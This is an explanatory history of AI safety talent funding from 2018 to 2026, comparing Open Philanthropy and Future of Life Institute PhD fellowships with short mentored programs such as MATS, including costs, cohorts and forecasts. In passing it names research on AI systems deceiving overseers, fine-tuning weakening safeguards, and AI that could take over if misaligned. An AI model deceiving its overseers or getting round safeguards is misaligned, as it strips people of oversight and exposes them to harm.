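# How AI safety training moved from PhD fellowships to short mentored programs, 2018 to 2026

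## Two ways to train an AI safety researcher

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. *AI safety technical research*, a career review by the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places most of the technical work on a spectrum between experiments on existing systems and conceptual or mathematical work on future ones. Anthropic, an AI company, lists among its research areas interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check). Work that only makes AI more capable generally does not count. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, for example, exclude it unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe.

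Until about 2022, funders who wanted more AI safety researchers mainly paid for PhDs. By 2026, most newcomers entered the field through short fellowships, which are mentored research programs of roughly two to six months (organisers have also called them residencies and scholar programs). Many of the people involved justified the change by saying that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) might arrive within years. But the money available, the supply of experienced staff and the amount of safety research inside AI companies also changed between 2018 and 2026, and each could explain part of the shift without any forecast about AI.

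A handful of organisations did much of the funding and training. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It expected to allocate around $1 billion in 2026 across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks (Coefficient Giving, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has supported PhD students in the field since 2021. MATS, a nonprofit that works mainly from Berkeley and London, has run the largest of the selective short fellowships since the winter of 2021-22. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable models. They hire safety researchers and lend their staff as mentors, and Anthropic and OpenAI now run their own fellowships.

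### The PhD

A PhD is a university degree that a student earns by doing research under a supervisor, writing a thesis and defending it before examiners. Oxford Brookes University, whose definition is standard, requires an original contribution to a discipline or profession and an in-depth understanding of its research methods.

The length of a PhD depends on the country. British universities typically register full-time candidates for four years, according to the *Doctorate Guide*, a handbook for doctoral candidates there. In the US, the 1,772 people who received computer science doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program, or 6.8 years from the start of graduate school. Their median age at the end was 30.4. These figures come from NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from the US government's statistics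 centre for science and engineering, and exclude students who left without a degree. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who started a PhD in Germany and quit, gives a range of three to seven years across countries.

For most of that time the student depends on one professor. Some professors hire a student for a specific grant-funded project, and others let students work on nearly anything they like, so two people with the same degree may have had very different amounts of practice at choosing problems. Universities generally require the degree of professors, and it can also help in policy work.

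A PhD fellowship pays a student's stipend, and often the university's fees, for up to about five years. The Future of Life Institute pays tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. Unusually, fellows who go to work for a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI within two years of finishing must agree to give half their gross pay to charity, because the institute regards such moves as harmful on balance. The institute took no applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsidered the program. Other funders still offer fellowships, including the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact with one another and with people. Its *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)* provides up to $40,000 a year for up to three years but does not cover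 tuition.

### The short fellowship

In a short fellowship, one person works full-time on one research project for a few months. The organisers pay each fellow a stipend and match them with a mentor, an experienced researcher who usually has a job elsewhere. They expect each fellow to produce something by the end, such as a paper, a policy brief or a dataset. Fellows don't write a thesis or earn a degree, and MATS (2026) suggests that people who mainly want coursework or a credential reconsider applying.

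MATS is the obvious example of a short mentored program. Its winter 2027 cohort runs for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, and fellows receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Those on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and then streams within them. Each stream consists of a mentor or mentoring team and their fellows. MATS's *Summer 2025* likens this to applying to PhD supervisors. That summer the program had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, or fewer than two fellows per mentor.

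Programs elsewhere follow much the same plan but vary in length. Pivotal brings about 25 fellows to London for nine weeks. Anthropic began with a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows in March 2025 and now runs four-month cohorts. OpenAI (2026) scheduled its first fellowship for nearly five months, from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027.

The company programs differ in who sets the agenda. Anthropic's own researchers mentor its fellows and pitch the project ideas they choose from. Pay is also higher. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week to fellows starting in May and July 2026, well over twice the MATS rate, though MATS adds housing and meals. The fellows are still outsiders. Anthropic's mostly use openly available models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's get credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems.

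Many fellows in the short programs stay on for an extension, a further period of funded months for selected fellows after the main program. At MATS it lasts 6 to 12 months and pays $7,680 a month, and the organisers select fellows based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work. According to MATS, about three quarters of fellows continue, and some 60% of the time people spend in the program falls in the extension. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months. A MATS fellow who takes the extension therefore trains for roughly 9 to 15 months in total, still less than half the length of a three-year PhD.

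Some people do both. Former Pivotal fellows have started PhDs at Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, written by a former student, recommends a fellowship as one way to find out whether to begin a doctorate. Others take neither route and go straight into an engineering job or work independently.

### Research leads and research managers

Much of the disagreement about the two routes concerns research leads. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, a set of career advice for people entering the field, distinguished leads from research helpers, who carry out projects that leads propose. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, an essay by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan that mainly gives Adam Gleave's views, uses "research lead" for someone who generates research ideas, filters them and decides how to respond to results. A lead needs a strong knowledge of AI alignment and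 machine learning and enough technical skill to run a project. Leads are set apart by their ability to produce a research agenda, a connected set of problems with reasons for working on them, and to supervise more junior people who pursue it.

When an experiment fails, a good research contributor, Gleave's term for someone who executes other people's ideas, quickly finds out whether the code was at fault, while a research lead has to decide whether the idea deserves another month. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead usually takes around five years.

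A research manager does a different job, despite the similar name. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, describes someone who talks to fellows and mentors, gives feedback on papers and checks that each project has a sound plan for getting where it needs to be. Applicants need two to five years of experience in some mixture of management, research, policy and mentoring, and a PhD is desirable but not required. In *About my Job*, a MATS research manager who worked in London during 2025 says that mentors are primarily responsible for supervising the research, while managers help with planning, progress, wellbeing and job applications, and do not always need a deep technical understanding of the project. The title does not mean the same thing everywhere, and *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* prefers "research coach" for the MATS role.

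### Timelines

A person's timelines are their estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold for transformative AI at systems capable enough to cause dramatic changes across civilisation. Ord's examples include the point at which AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, and the point at which it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord concedes that these are vague and could come years apart, but prefers them to more precise definitions because the purpose of the forecast is to learn how soon a person's work on AI must have its effect.

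An estimate of this sort spreads probability over many years. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who led the scenario *AI 2027* and is known for expecting transformative AI soon. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that it arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone has "short timelines" when most of the probability lies within a few years. Forecasts can also change substantially over time. A graph in Forethought's edition of *Broad Timelines* shows the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some people use to mean roughly the same thing as transformative AI, falling from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years.

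The longer a researcher trains, the less time may be left to do research before transformative AI arrives. A student who started an American computer science PhD in September 2026 and took the median 5.7 years would finish around May 2032. On Kokotajlo's numbers, there is a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives before late January 2029, in the third year of the degree, and a 63% chance that it arrives before late January 2033, about eight months after graduation. Gleave calculates more simply that if it takes five years to become a research lead, no time remains if transformative AI is five years away, and about five years remain if it is ten years away. Neither calculation estimates how much a person with either kind of training could do in the years available.

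### Three separate questions

It is easy to confuse the claim that a particular person should not do a PhD with the claims that nobody should fund PhDs or that PhDs do not produce the researchers the field needs. Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the others.

What a person should do depends on the offers they have. *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* describes a typical case, a master's student in Amsterdam who had come to think there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years. The student had planned on a PhD but was now considering engineering. The forecast matters to that choice, but so do the quality of the particular supervisor, the student's right to work in a given country, and whether any fellowship or employer would accept them.

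A funder choosing among many people has to consider counterfactual impact, the difference its money makes compared with what the recipients would have done without it. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to graduate degrees as well as career changes of three to six months. Its managers may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from another source, but they will consider someone whose existing funding comes with heavy teaching duties or limits on the research topic. This matters particularly for PhDs, since 87% of the people who received American computer science doctorates in 2024 had received tuition remission, according to NCSES. A PhD could be an excellent choice for a student but a poor use of a grant if the university would have paid anyway. A short fellowship could also be a poor use of money if the recipient was about to get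 a job in the field.

A grant can help and still make only a modest difference. Bryce Cai, who used one from Coefficient Giving to move into AI safety from a computational biology startup, estimates that without it the move would have happened several months later. Without support from the same program, Cecil Abungu would probably have had to take other work to finance a PhD at Cambridge. Individuals can make the same kind of comparison when deciding whether to do a PhD. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that a safety-minded student may take a university place from someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation that loses one applicant will probably hire another who cares about the same problems.

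What kind of researcher each route produces is a factual question, but it is the hardest of the three to settle because both routes admit people who already look likely to succeed. A commenter on Gleave's essay defends PhDs on the grounds that students with flawed advisors mostly became fine researchers, but concedes that the admission process may explain much of their success. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of its applicants, so it is also hard to tell how much the fellowship contributes to what its fellows do next.

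## PhD fellowships as the main investment, 2018 to 2022

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy chose seven doctoral students from more than 180 applicants as the first class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship. Their fellowships cost about $1,245,000 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. A new class followed each year until 2022.

Open Philanthropy also made two smaller grants in 2018. It gave two AI researchers about $159,000 in scholarships, as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting early-career people who shared its values. It gave $150,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, to help programmers and other technical people change careers. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018) describes stipends and guidance for transitions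 of three to six months, about the length of today's short fellowships. A single class of PhD students received about eight times as much money as the retraining program.

The fellowship was still a small part of the funder's grantmaking. Holden Karnofsky, one of the funder's founders, reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that it made well over $100 million in grants in 2018. The first class of fellows received roughly 1% of that. The largest AI grant that year went to Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre.

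### What the fellowship offered and what it was for

Open Philanthropy gave fellows a stipend of $40,000 a year and another $10,000 a year for research, and paid their tuition and fees. Under the 2020 terms, listed in UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Full-time students in any country could apply.

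*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), the call for the 2022 class, offered up to five years of support with the possibility of renewal. It also invited applications from students who already had funding but liked the fellowship's mission and community. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to pay for students whose universities would have supported them anyway, which suggests it wanted more than additional PhDs.

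The fellowship's stated aims hardly changed from year to year. It wanted to support a small group of promising researchers and build a community among them, with gatherings planned once or twice a year. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI central to one's research. Open Philanthropy gave fellows what it called a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable and to act on their conclusions.

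These terms did not require fellows to work on AI safety, and the research of the early classes ranged widely. In the 2018 class, Aditi Raghunathan was trying to make machine learning provably reliable against adversaries and Ruth Fong was studying the internal representations of neural networks, both topics close to safety research. Noam Brown, in the same class, had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* lists Smitha Milli, who worked on systems that learn what people want despite their irrational behaviour, and Aidan Gomez, who worked on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Cody Coleman, from the 2020 class, was looking for ways to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce. Neither Gomez's nor Coleman's work would normally have qualified for a Future of Life Institute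 fellowship.

More fellows in the last class seemed to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each fellow at selection. None of the seven biographies from 2018 describe the person's research with the word "align" or one of its forms. One does in each of the next three classes, and seven of the eleven do in 2022. This count is a crude measure. It misses some people who clearly belong in it, such as Adam Gleave, who worked on how AI systems learn human values, and the word itself may have become more common. But the jump is too large to put down to vocabulary alone, and four of the seven fellows counted in 2022 also held awards from the Future of Life Institute, which funded only safety work.

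Open Philanthropy did not explain in its announcements why it would fund students outside safety research. Judging from the program's design, one plausible reason is that a respected machine learning researcher who takes the risks seriously can influence colleagues whom a safety specialist would not reach. A student can also get a professor interested in a new subject.

A more ordinary argument for PhD fellowships is that students who bring their own money can choose better supervisors and topics, and can avoid teaching. One objection is that many universities already fund their students. Another is that even a student with a fellowship usually has to work on something the supervisor cares about to get much help, so the money gives them less freedom than it seems to. The second objection is weaker when the student has already found a supervisor who works on safety. Gleave's classmate Cassidy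 Laidlaw, for instance, was studying under Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan at Berkeley and working on aligning AI systems with human values.

### Five classes and what they cost

The figures below are Open Philanthropy's estimates, and the cost per fellow is calculated from them. Its list of grants includes no class of fellows after 2022, for reasons that are part of the history of the first short fellowships.

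| Class | Fellows | Estimated cost | Applicants | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | over 180 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | over 175 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | over 380 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | $1,000,000 | 397 | $200,000 to $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | not given | $167,000 |

Open Philanthropy named 41 fellows across the five classes, with total funding of about $8.7 million, or roughly $212,000 each. The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2020 while the classes stayed small, so the share of applicants who won a fellowship fell from 4–5% in 2019 to about 1% in 2021.

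Five years of stipend and research money come to $250,000 before tuition. Most of the averages in the last column are lower, mainly because most fellows were partway through their degrees. Only 6 of the 41 were about to begin a PhD when Open Philanthropy chose them, and the other 35 had already enrolled. A student who joined at the end of the second year, under terms that ended with the fifth, would draw three years of support. Gleave was already in the fifth year of a PhD at Berkeley in 2022. The averages therefore don't show the cost of training one researcher, or that the fellowship got cheaper in 2022.

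Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute split the cost of five of the eleven 2022 fellows equally, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. If the $1,840,000 for 2022 covers only Open Philanthropy's share, it paid for the equivalent of eight and a half fellows at about $216,000 each, close to the average for the whole program. Laidlaw also deferred the award until 2023.

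Tuition also varies between universities. Of the 41 fellows, 12 were at Berkeley, 11 at Stanford, and four each at MIT and Oxford. Open Philanthropy warned that future tuition and exchange rates made all its totals uncertain, and it did not break them down by person, so it is hard to say why the 2019 class, most of whom were also already enrolled, cost so much more per head than the others.

The grant records disagree slightly. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* gives a total of $1,000,000 for four fellows but includes five biographies. Good Ventures, the foundation that financed the grants, has an entry with the same title that lists five fellows and $1,300,000. The missing $300,000 is about what a full five-year award might cost at an American university, so Open Philanthropy's total probably leaves one person out. For 2018, Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship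 — 2018 Class* gives the lower figure, $1,135,000, which is $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's. These differences are small compared with the roughly $9 million that Open Philanthropy spent on 41 students overall.

### How much time a PhD assumed

In its class announcements, Open Philanthropy wrote that progress in AI "may eventually" change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did, but gave no date. In the review of 2018, Karnofsky mentioned a "nontrivial likelihood" that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036, and listed this among the debatable beliefs that drove the organisation's priorities. Open Philanthropy planned to spend part of 2019 examining the arguments for and against that belief.

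Karnofsky did not connect that belief to the fellowship, so any link between them is inferred, though the two are reasonably consistent. Michael Janner, who was about to start at Berkeley when he joined the first class, would have finished in 2023 after five years, or early in 2024 at the median American pace, leaving around 12 years before 2036. Erik Jenner, about to start at the same university in 2022, would have had about nine years after a five-year degree. A "nontrivial" chance by 2036 also allows for most of the probability to lie later. Someone with that forecast could sensibly fund a long training, whereas someone who expected transformative AI by 2030 would have expected Jenner to have only about three years to use his.

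The fellowship chose students who had already begun their PhDs, so the wait for them to graduate was shorter than "five-year fellowship" suggests. The 2018 class included several people well into their doctorates, and one of them, Chris Maddison, was already a research scientist at DeepMind. PhD students also do research while they train, and the fellowship's gatherings were meant to be useful from the first year, so the grant could have an effect before a fellow graduated. Most of the benefit of funding a research career comes after the degree, so the fellowship's long-term bet was on the careers that followed.

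### The Future of Life Institute's fellowships

The Future of Life Institute began its own program three years after Open Philanthropy. In July 2021, Gilgallon (2021) announced in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* $25 million in grants over several years for reducing existential risk. The money came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and from the community around the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. Part of it would fund Buterin Fellowships to increase the supply of talent. The institute had not yet settled on doctorates and was considering high school summer programs, college internships, and graduate and postdoctoral fellowships.

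The institute first offered PhD and postdoctoral awards. PhD students received the same stipend and research money as Open Philanthropy's fellows, but the institute restricted the subject much more tightly. Applicants had to plan work on "AI existential safety", which it defined as research into the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or technical research that could help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Its examples include interpretability research that helps predict whether a system will behave catastrophically in new situations, and ways to give AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources.

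The institute also tried to reach people earlier. The original terms, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley circulated in its *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), limited the fellowships to people starting a PhD in 2022. Shortlisted applicants could claim back the fees for applying to up to five PhD programs and could attend a session about where in academia they might work. A grant at that stage can affect whether someone starts a doctorate and whom they choose as a supervisor.

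By the time the institute named its winners, it had also opened the fellowship to existing students, but only those who would not otherwise have had funding for existential safety research. Open Philanthropy took roughly the opposite approach by inviting students who already had funding.

The institute's postdoctoral fellowships paid $80,000 a year in the US, Britain and Canada, with up to $10,000 for research costs. The first award was for three years, subject to a satisfactory progress report each year. In the first round, a panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow from almost 100 applications (Jones 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). The postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how rational agents reason and act.

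The institute shared the costs of five of the eight PhD fellows with Open Philanthropy: Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin and Johannes Treutlein. The two programs together therefore supported 14 different PhD students in 2022. The overlap also weakened the case that the institute's money made a difference, at least for these five, because another funder had judged them worth a full fellowship.

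Later classes were much smaller. The Future of Life Institute lists two new PhD fellows in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025 and three in 2026, before the pause. The first class therefore makes up nearly half of the 17 PhD fellows it has named. The institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists only four postdoctoral fellows in total.

### What became of the fellows

Open Philanthropy's biographies of the 41 fellows end at their selection, so they don't cover whether the fellows finished their degrees or were still working on AI safety in 2026. Later information is easiest to find for the five students with joint awards, because the Future of Life Institute keeps an updated list of fellows and some of their publications.

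Jin has gone furthest in academia and is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The institute lists 11 papers from Jin's group, the Jinesis AI Lab, under AI safety. *Cooperate or Collapse*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, is about whether groups of AI agents can learn to share resources sustainably. Another is about how easily fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a new purpose, can weaken the model's safeguards.

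Anwar and Chen co-wrote a 2023 survey of the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Another co-author was Stephen Casper, who held an award from the institute but not from Open Philanthropy, and this is a small sign that fellows from the same class worked together. The institute lists no publications for Jenner or Treutlein, but its list is clearly selective, so an empty entry is not evidence that someone left the field. Gleave, who was in the last Open Philanthropy class but did not have a joint award, later argued publicly that more people entering AI safety should do PhDs.

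Four of the 41 fellows have a documented contribution to safety research or to the debate over training. The true number is probably higher, since the count is little evidence about the other 37. It is no evidence about the first four classes, because all four fellows were in the 2022 class.

Even a complete count would not show what the funding caused. Open Philanthropy chose from students already admitted to good universities. Before the fellowship began, four of the first fifteen fellows had won a best-paper award at a leading machine learning conference. Maddison had also been a founding member of the project that built AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Fellows like these would probably have done well on a university stipend.

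A fairer test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. There must have been many of these in 2020, when there were more than 380 applications for ten places, but Open Philanthropy's announcements include no such comparison.

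## The first short fellowships and the end of Open Philanthropy's PhD program, 2021 to 2023

In December 2021, while Open Philanthropy was considering applications for its last class of PhD fellows, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) announced a much shorter way into the field, a program called ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS). In a trial, SERI had just paid some newcomers to spend ten hours a week for six weeks reading and writing about alignment theory, by which it meant reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. Those who did well would get two months of research under Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who supervised everyone in the trial.

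SERI wanted to help people get from a reading group to a job. Newcomers could learn the basic arguments in a course such as AGI Safety Fundamentals, run by organisers in Cambridge, but few places would then let them try the work. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recall in *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, that many openings for junior researchers were informal. Some people found a mentor by sending a cold email or meeting someone at a conference.

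Most other programs took a different form. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small teams to work part-time on a research project, began in 2018, the same year as the Open Phil AI Fellowship. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, taught machine learning engineering in an intensive course called MLAB, and ARENA later offered similar training in London. SPAR started at Berkeley in 2023 and matched part-time students with mentors.

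The programs most similar to MATS were summer fellowships. PIBBSS recruited researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences, and in June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave it $180,200 to accept more fellows than planned and to run a local residency. The fund also paid $134,532 in stipends for that year's summer residence at CHERI, a Swiss group. In Cambridge, the Existential Risks Alliance (ERA) ran a summer fellowship that Open Philanthropy began supporting in January 2023. A year later Open Philanthropy gave it another £809,000, or about $1 million, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance*.

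MATS seems to have grown faster than any of these. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists $195,000 in early grants from Open Philanthropy for the two-month program. Open Philanthropy gave $1,008,127 for the second cohort, in the summer of 2022, according to its own *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*, and the Long-Term Future Fund added $316,000. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so most of this funding came from one source. That year Open Philanthropy spent more than half as much on a single MATS cohort as on its last PhD class.

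### How MATS worked in its first two years

The basic plan of MATS hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, but the number of mentors and the length of the extension did.

| Cohort | Mentors | Before the research phase | Research phase | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 | 1 | Six weeks of reading and writing, 10 hours a week | Two months | Possible, if the research was good |
| Summer 2022 | 6 or 7 | Four weeks of reading, then a two-week research sprint | Eight weeks | At the mentor's discretion |
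| Winter 2022–23 | 17 advertised | Six weeks online, 10–20 hours a week | Eight weeks | Two months advertised, four by May 2023 |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | Online course and reading set by mentors | Eight weeks | Four months |

The organisers chose mentors first and fellows second. In its call for the summer of 2022, SERI said mentors' time was the main limit on the program and promised to be very flexible about how they worked, even letting them leave at any time. It also wanted mentors with different research agendas, because nobody had yet established which approach to alignment was right and a varied set of projects was less likely to fail all at once. Two years later, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors, and a panel of 12 advisors rated them.

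SERI found Hubinger's first fellows by asking discussion leaders in the Cambridge course to recommend promising participants, whom it then interviewed. From the summer of 2022 anyone could apply, but each mentor set written questions, some of them hard, and SERI assessed applicants separately for each stream they applied to. It preferred to risk rejecting a strong applicant rather than admitting a weak one, which makes sense if a weak fellow takes up a mentor's limited time.

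The training phase was partly a second round of selection. Each person in the first trial took an existing piece of alignment research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for sharing research), and wrote a clearer and longer version of it. Hubinger read the results and decided who would continue. In the summer of 2022 SERI replaced this exercise with four weeks of reading and a two-week sprint on a research problem, after which the mentor could still turn a fellow away.

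One commenter on the summer call thought this would put off cautious applicants, because an undergraduate who turned down another summer job for MATS might be dropped in mid-July. The commenter compared the arrangement to PhD programs that admit a student straight into one lab, and suggested copying programs that let students rotate through several labs before choosing.

Fellows who got through moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research, with shared housing and offices. SERI told applicants for the winter of 2022–23 to expect one or two hours a week with their mentor, or 8 to 16 hours over the whole research phase, plus messages in between. Mentors chose the initial direction and expected fellows to develop their own as the program went on. Two or three seminars or workshops a week taught some of the background.

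A month into the Berkeley phase, each fellow had to submit a research plan. MATS said in May 2023 that the plan had to describe the AI catastrophe scenario the project addressed, explain how the project would help, and list intended results with deadlines. The requirement was meant to stop fellows from simply deferring to their mentors. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged from their mentors'.

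The job that MATS later renamed research management dates from the winter of 2022–23, when MATS hired Scholar Support staff to meet fellows individually and help them plan and get past obstacles. Because the staff did not evaluate them, fellows could admit to problems that they would rather not take to their mentors.

At the end, fellows presented their findings to one another and to professional researchers. In the summer and winter programs of 2022, they could earn $6,000 for completing the training and another $16,000 for completing the research phase. The best fellows could then apply for an extension. MATS explained in 2023 that it is sometimes hard to recognise a promising researcher in two months.

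Sixty fellows and 15 mentors took part in MATS in the summer of 2023, and eight full-time staff ran the program. MATS estimated that it spent about $35,000 per fellow, excluding staff time, which was roughly a sixth of the average of $212,000 that Open Philanthropy spent per PhD fellow.

In May 2023 the typical MATS fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. Only about 10% were undergraduates, and roughly another 10% were postdoctoral researchers. Many were already training at a university and went to MATS for a mentor in AI safety, which their department might not have had, rather than as a substitute for a PhD.

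### Why the Open Phil AI Fellowship ended

Open Philanthropy awarded its last class of AI PhD fellowships in April 2022. By 2023 its guide for applicants listed six open programs, including one for organisers of university groups and another for translating articles, but not the AI fellowship. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a reason for ending it.

The best-documented explanation is a shortage of staff. Daniel Dewey, the program officer who investigated the grants for the 2021 class, had left by May 2021. Asya Bergal, a program associate at Open Philanthropy who also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, issued the call for the 2022 class. Bergal described splitting work time evenly between AI and building the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

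Ajeya Cotra took over technical safety grants in November 2022. It is unclear whether anyone had done that job full-time since Dewey left. Well into 2023, Cotra was still the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked primarily on funding technical safety research, though another was due to join in October. Cotra mostly renewed existing grants and considered proposals from trusted advisors, and put off open calls for applications because nobody would have had time to read them. The AI fellowship, which had drawn almost 400 applications in 2021, was too large for one person to run.

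This explanation is incomplete because the fellowship continued for another full class after Dewey left. Open Philanthropy also nearly doubled its staff in 2022 (Berger 2023, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*). All three of its teams that worked on AI were still short of people in 2023, but it could presumably have assigned the fellowship to a new hire if it had wanted to keep the program. The shortage explains why the program was hard to run, but not why Open Philanthropy did not find someone to run it.

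Lack of money is a less convincing explanation. Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value in 2022, which forced much harder choices between causes. Yet it recommended over $650 million in grants that year, up from about $400 million in 2021, and significantly increased its spending on the long-term future, which included AI. The last PhD class cost less than 0.3% of the 2022 total.

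Open Philanthropy may have come to like this kind of grant less, as its closure of another program suggests. The *Century Fellowship* gave people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years to work on whatever they thought would most improve the long-term future. Open Philanthropy closed it in September 2023, explaining that shorter grants, or grants tied to specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases, so a separate program was an inefficient use of staff time. It added that recent changes in the funding landscape were not the main reason.

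Open Philanthropy's reasons for closing the Century Fellowship could also have applied to the AI fellowship, which was also long and came with few conditions. But Open Philanthropy gave those reasons over a year after the last class of AI fellows and did not mention PhD students. A PhD is also a more specific activity than two years of free exploration. The closure suggests something about the funder's preferences, but it does not explain why the AI fellowship ended.

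### The collapse of FTX

The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, financed the Future Fund, a large new source of grants for AI safety and related causes. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many people lost funding they were counting on.

The timing makes FTX's collapse an unlikely cause of the fellowship's end. Bergal sent out the call for the 2022 class in mid-October 2021. On the same schedule, Open Philanthropy would have opened applications for a 2023 class several weeks before FTX failed. The collapse may well have made it harder to restart the program, because Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, and Cotra spent the first few months in the job assessing them full-time.

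The short programs were affected too. SERI's call for the winter of 2022–23 suggested that fellows might later apply to the Future Fund for money to work independently. Applications to the program closed on October 24, and the Future Fund no longer existed when the research phase began in January.

The Long-Term Future Fund, the other source SERI had suggested, soon ran short of money too. It raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available for work on the long-term future. Bergal and colleagues estimate that under the new standard they would have rejected 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. In July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put roughly 40% of the grants it would otherwise have approved on hold.

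However, demand rose. The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, and MATS had many more qualified applicants than places. A funder in this position has a strong reason to prefer cheaper forms of training, whatever it thinks about the future of AI. MATS responded by cutting its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24, which paid for about 18 more fellows.

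The crisis slowed the growth of short fellowships but didn't stop it. Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture, a London AI company, $245,000 in April 2023 for its work with SERI on MATS, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*. The 60-person summer cohort followed.

### PhD funding after the fellowship

Open Philanthropy continued to fund PhDs after 2022 through another program, which it had launched in 2020 specifically to support graduate study and now calls career development and transition funding. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had recently opened this program to people later in their careers and stated more clearly that it would also fund independent study, unpaid internships and other ways of changing direction. Its first example of someone it might support was a final-year undergraduate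 who wanted a master's or PhD in machine learning to work on AI risk.

When Open Philanthropy announced the changes, it wrote that its views about the impact of funding graduate study had not changed. It expected graduate study to remain a large fraction of the program's grants. The wider terms mostly described what the program was already doing.

This funding was similar in size to the fellowship's. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* gives a total of about $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024, or $2.3 million a year, compared with an average of $1.7 million a year for the five AI fellowship classes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer money also went to people working on biological risks and to activities other than degrees. No public breakdown shows how many machine learning PhDs it paid for.

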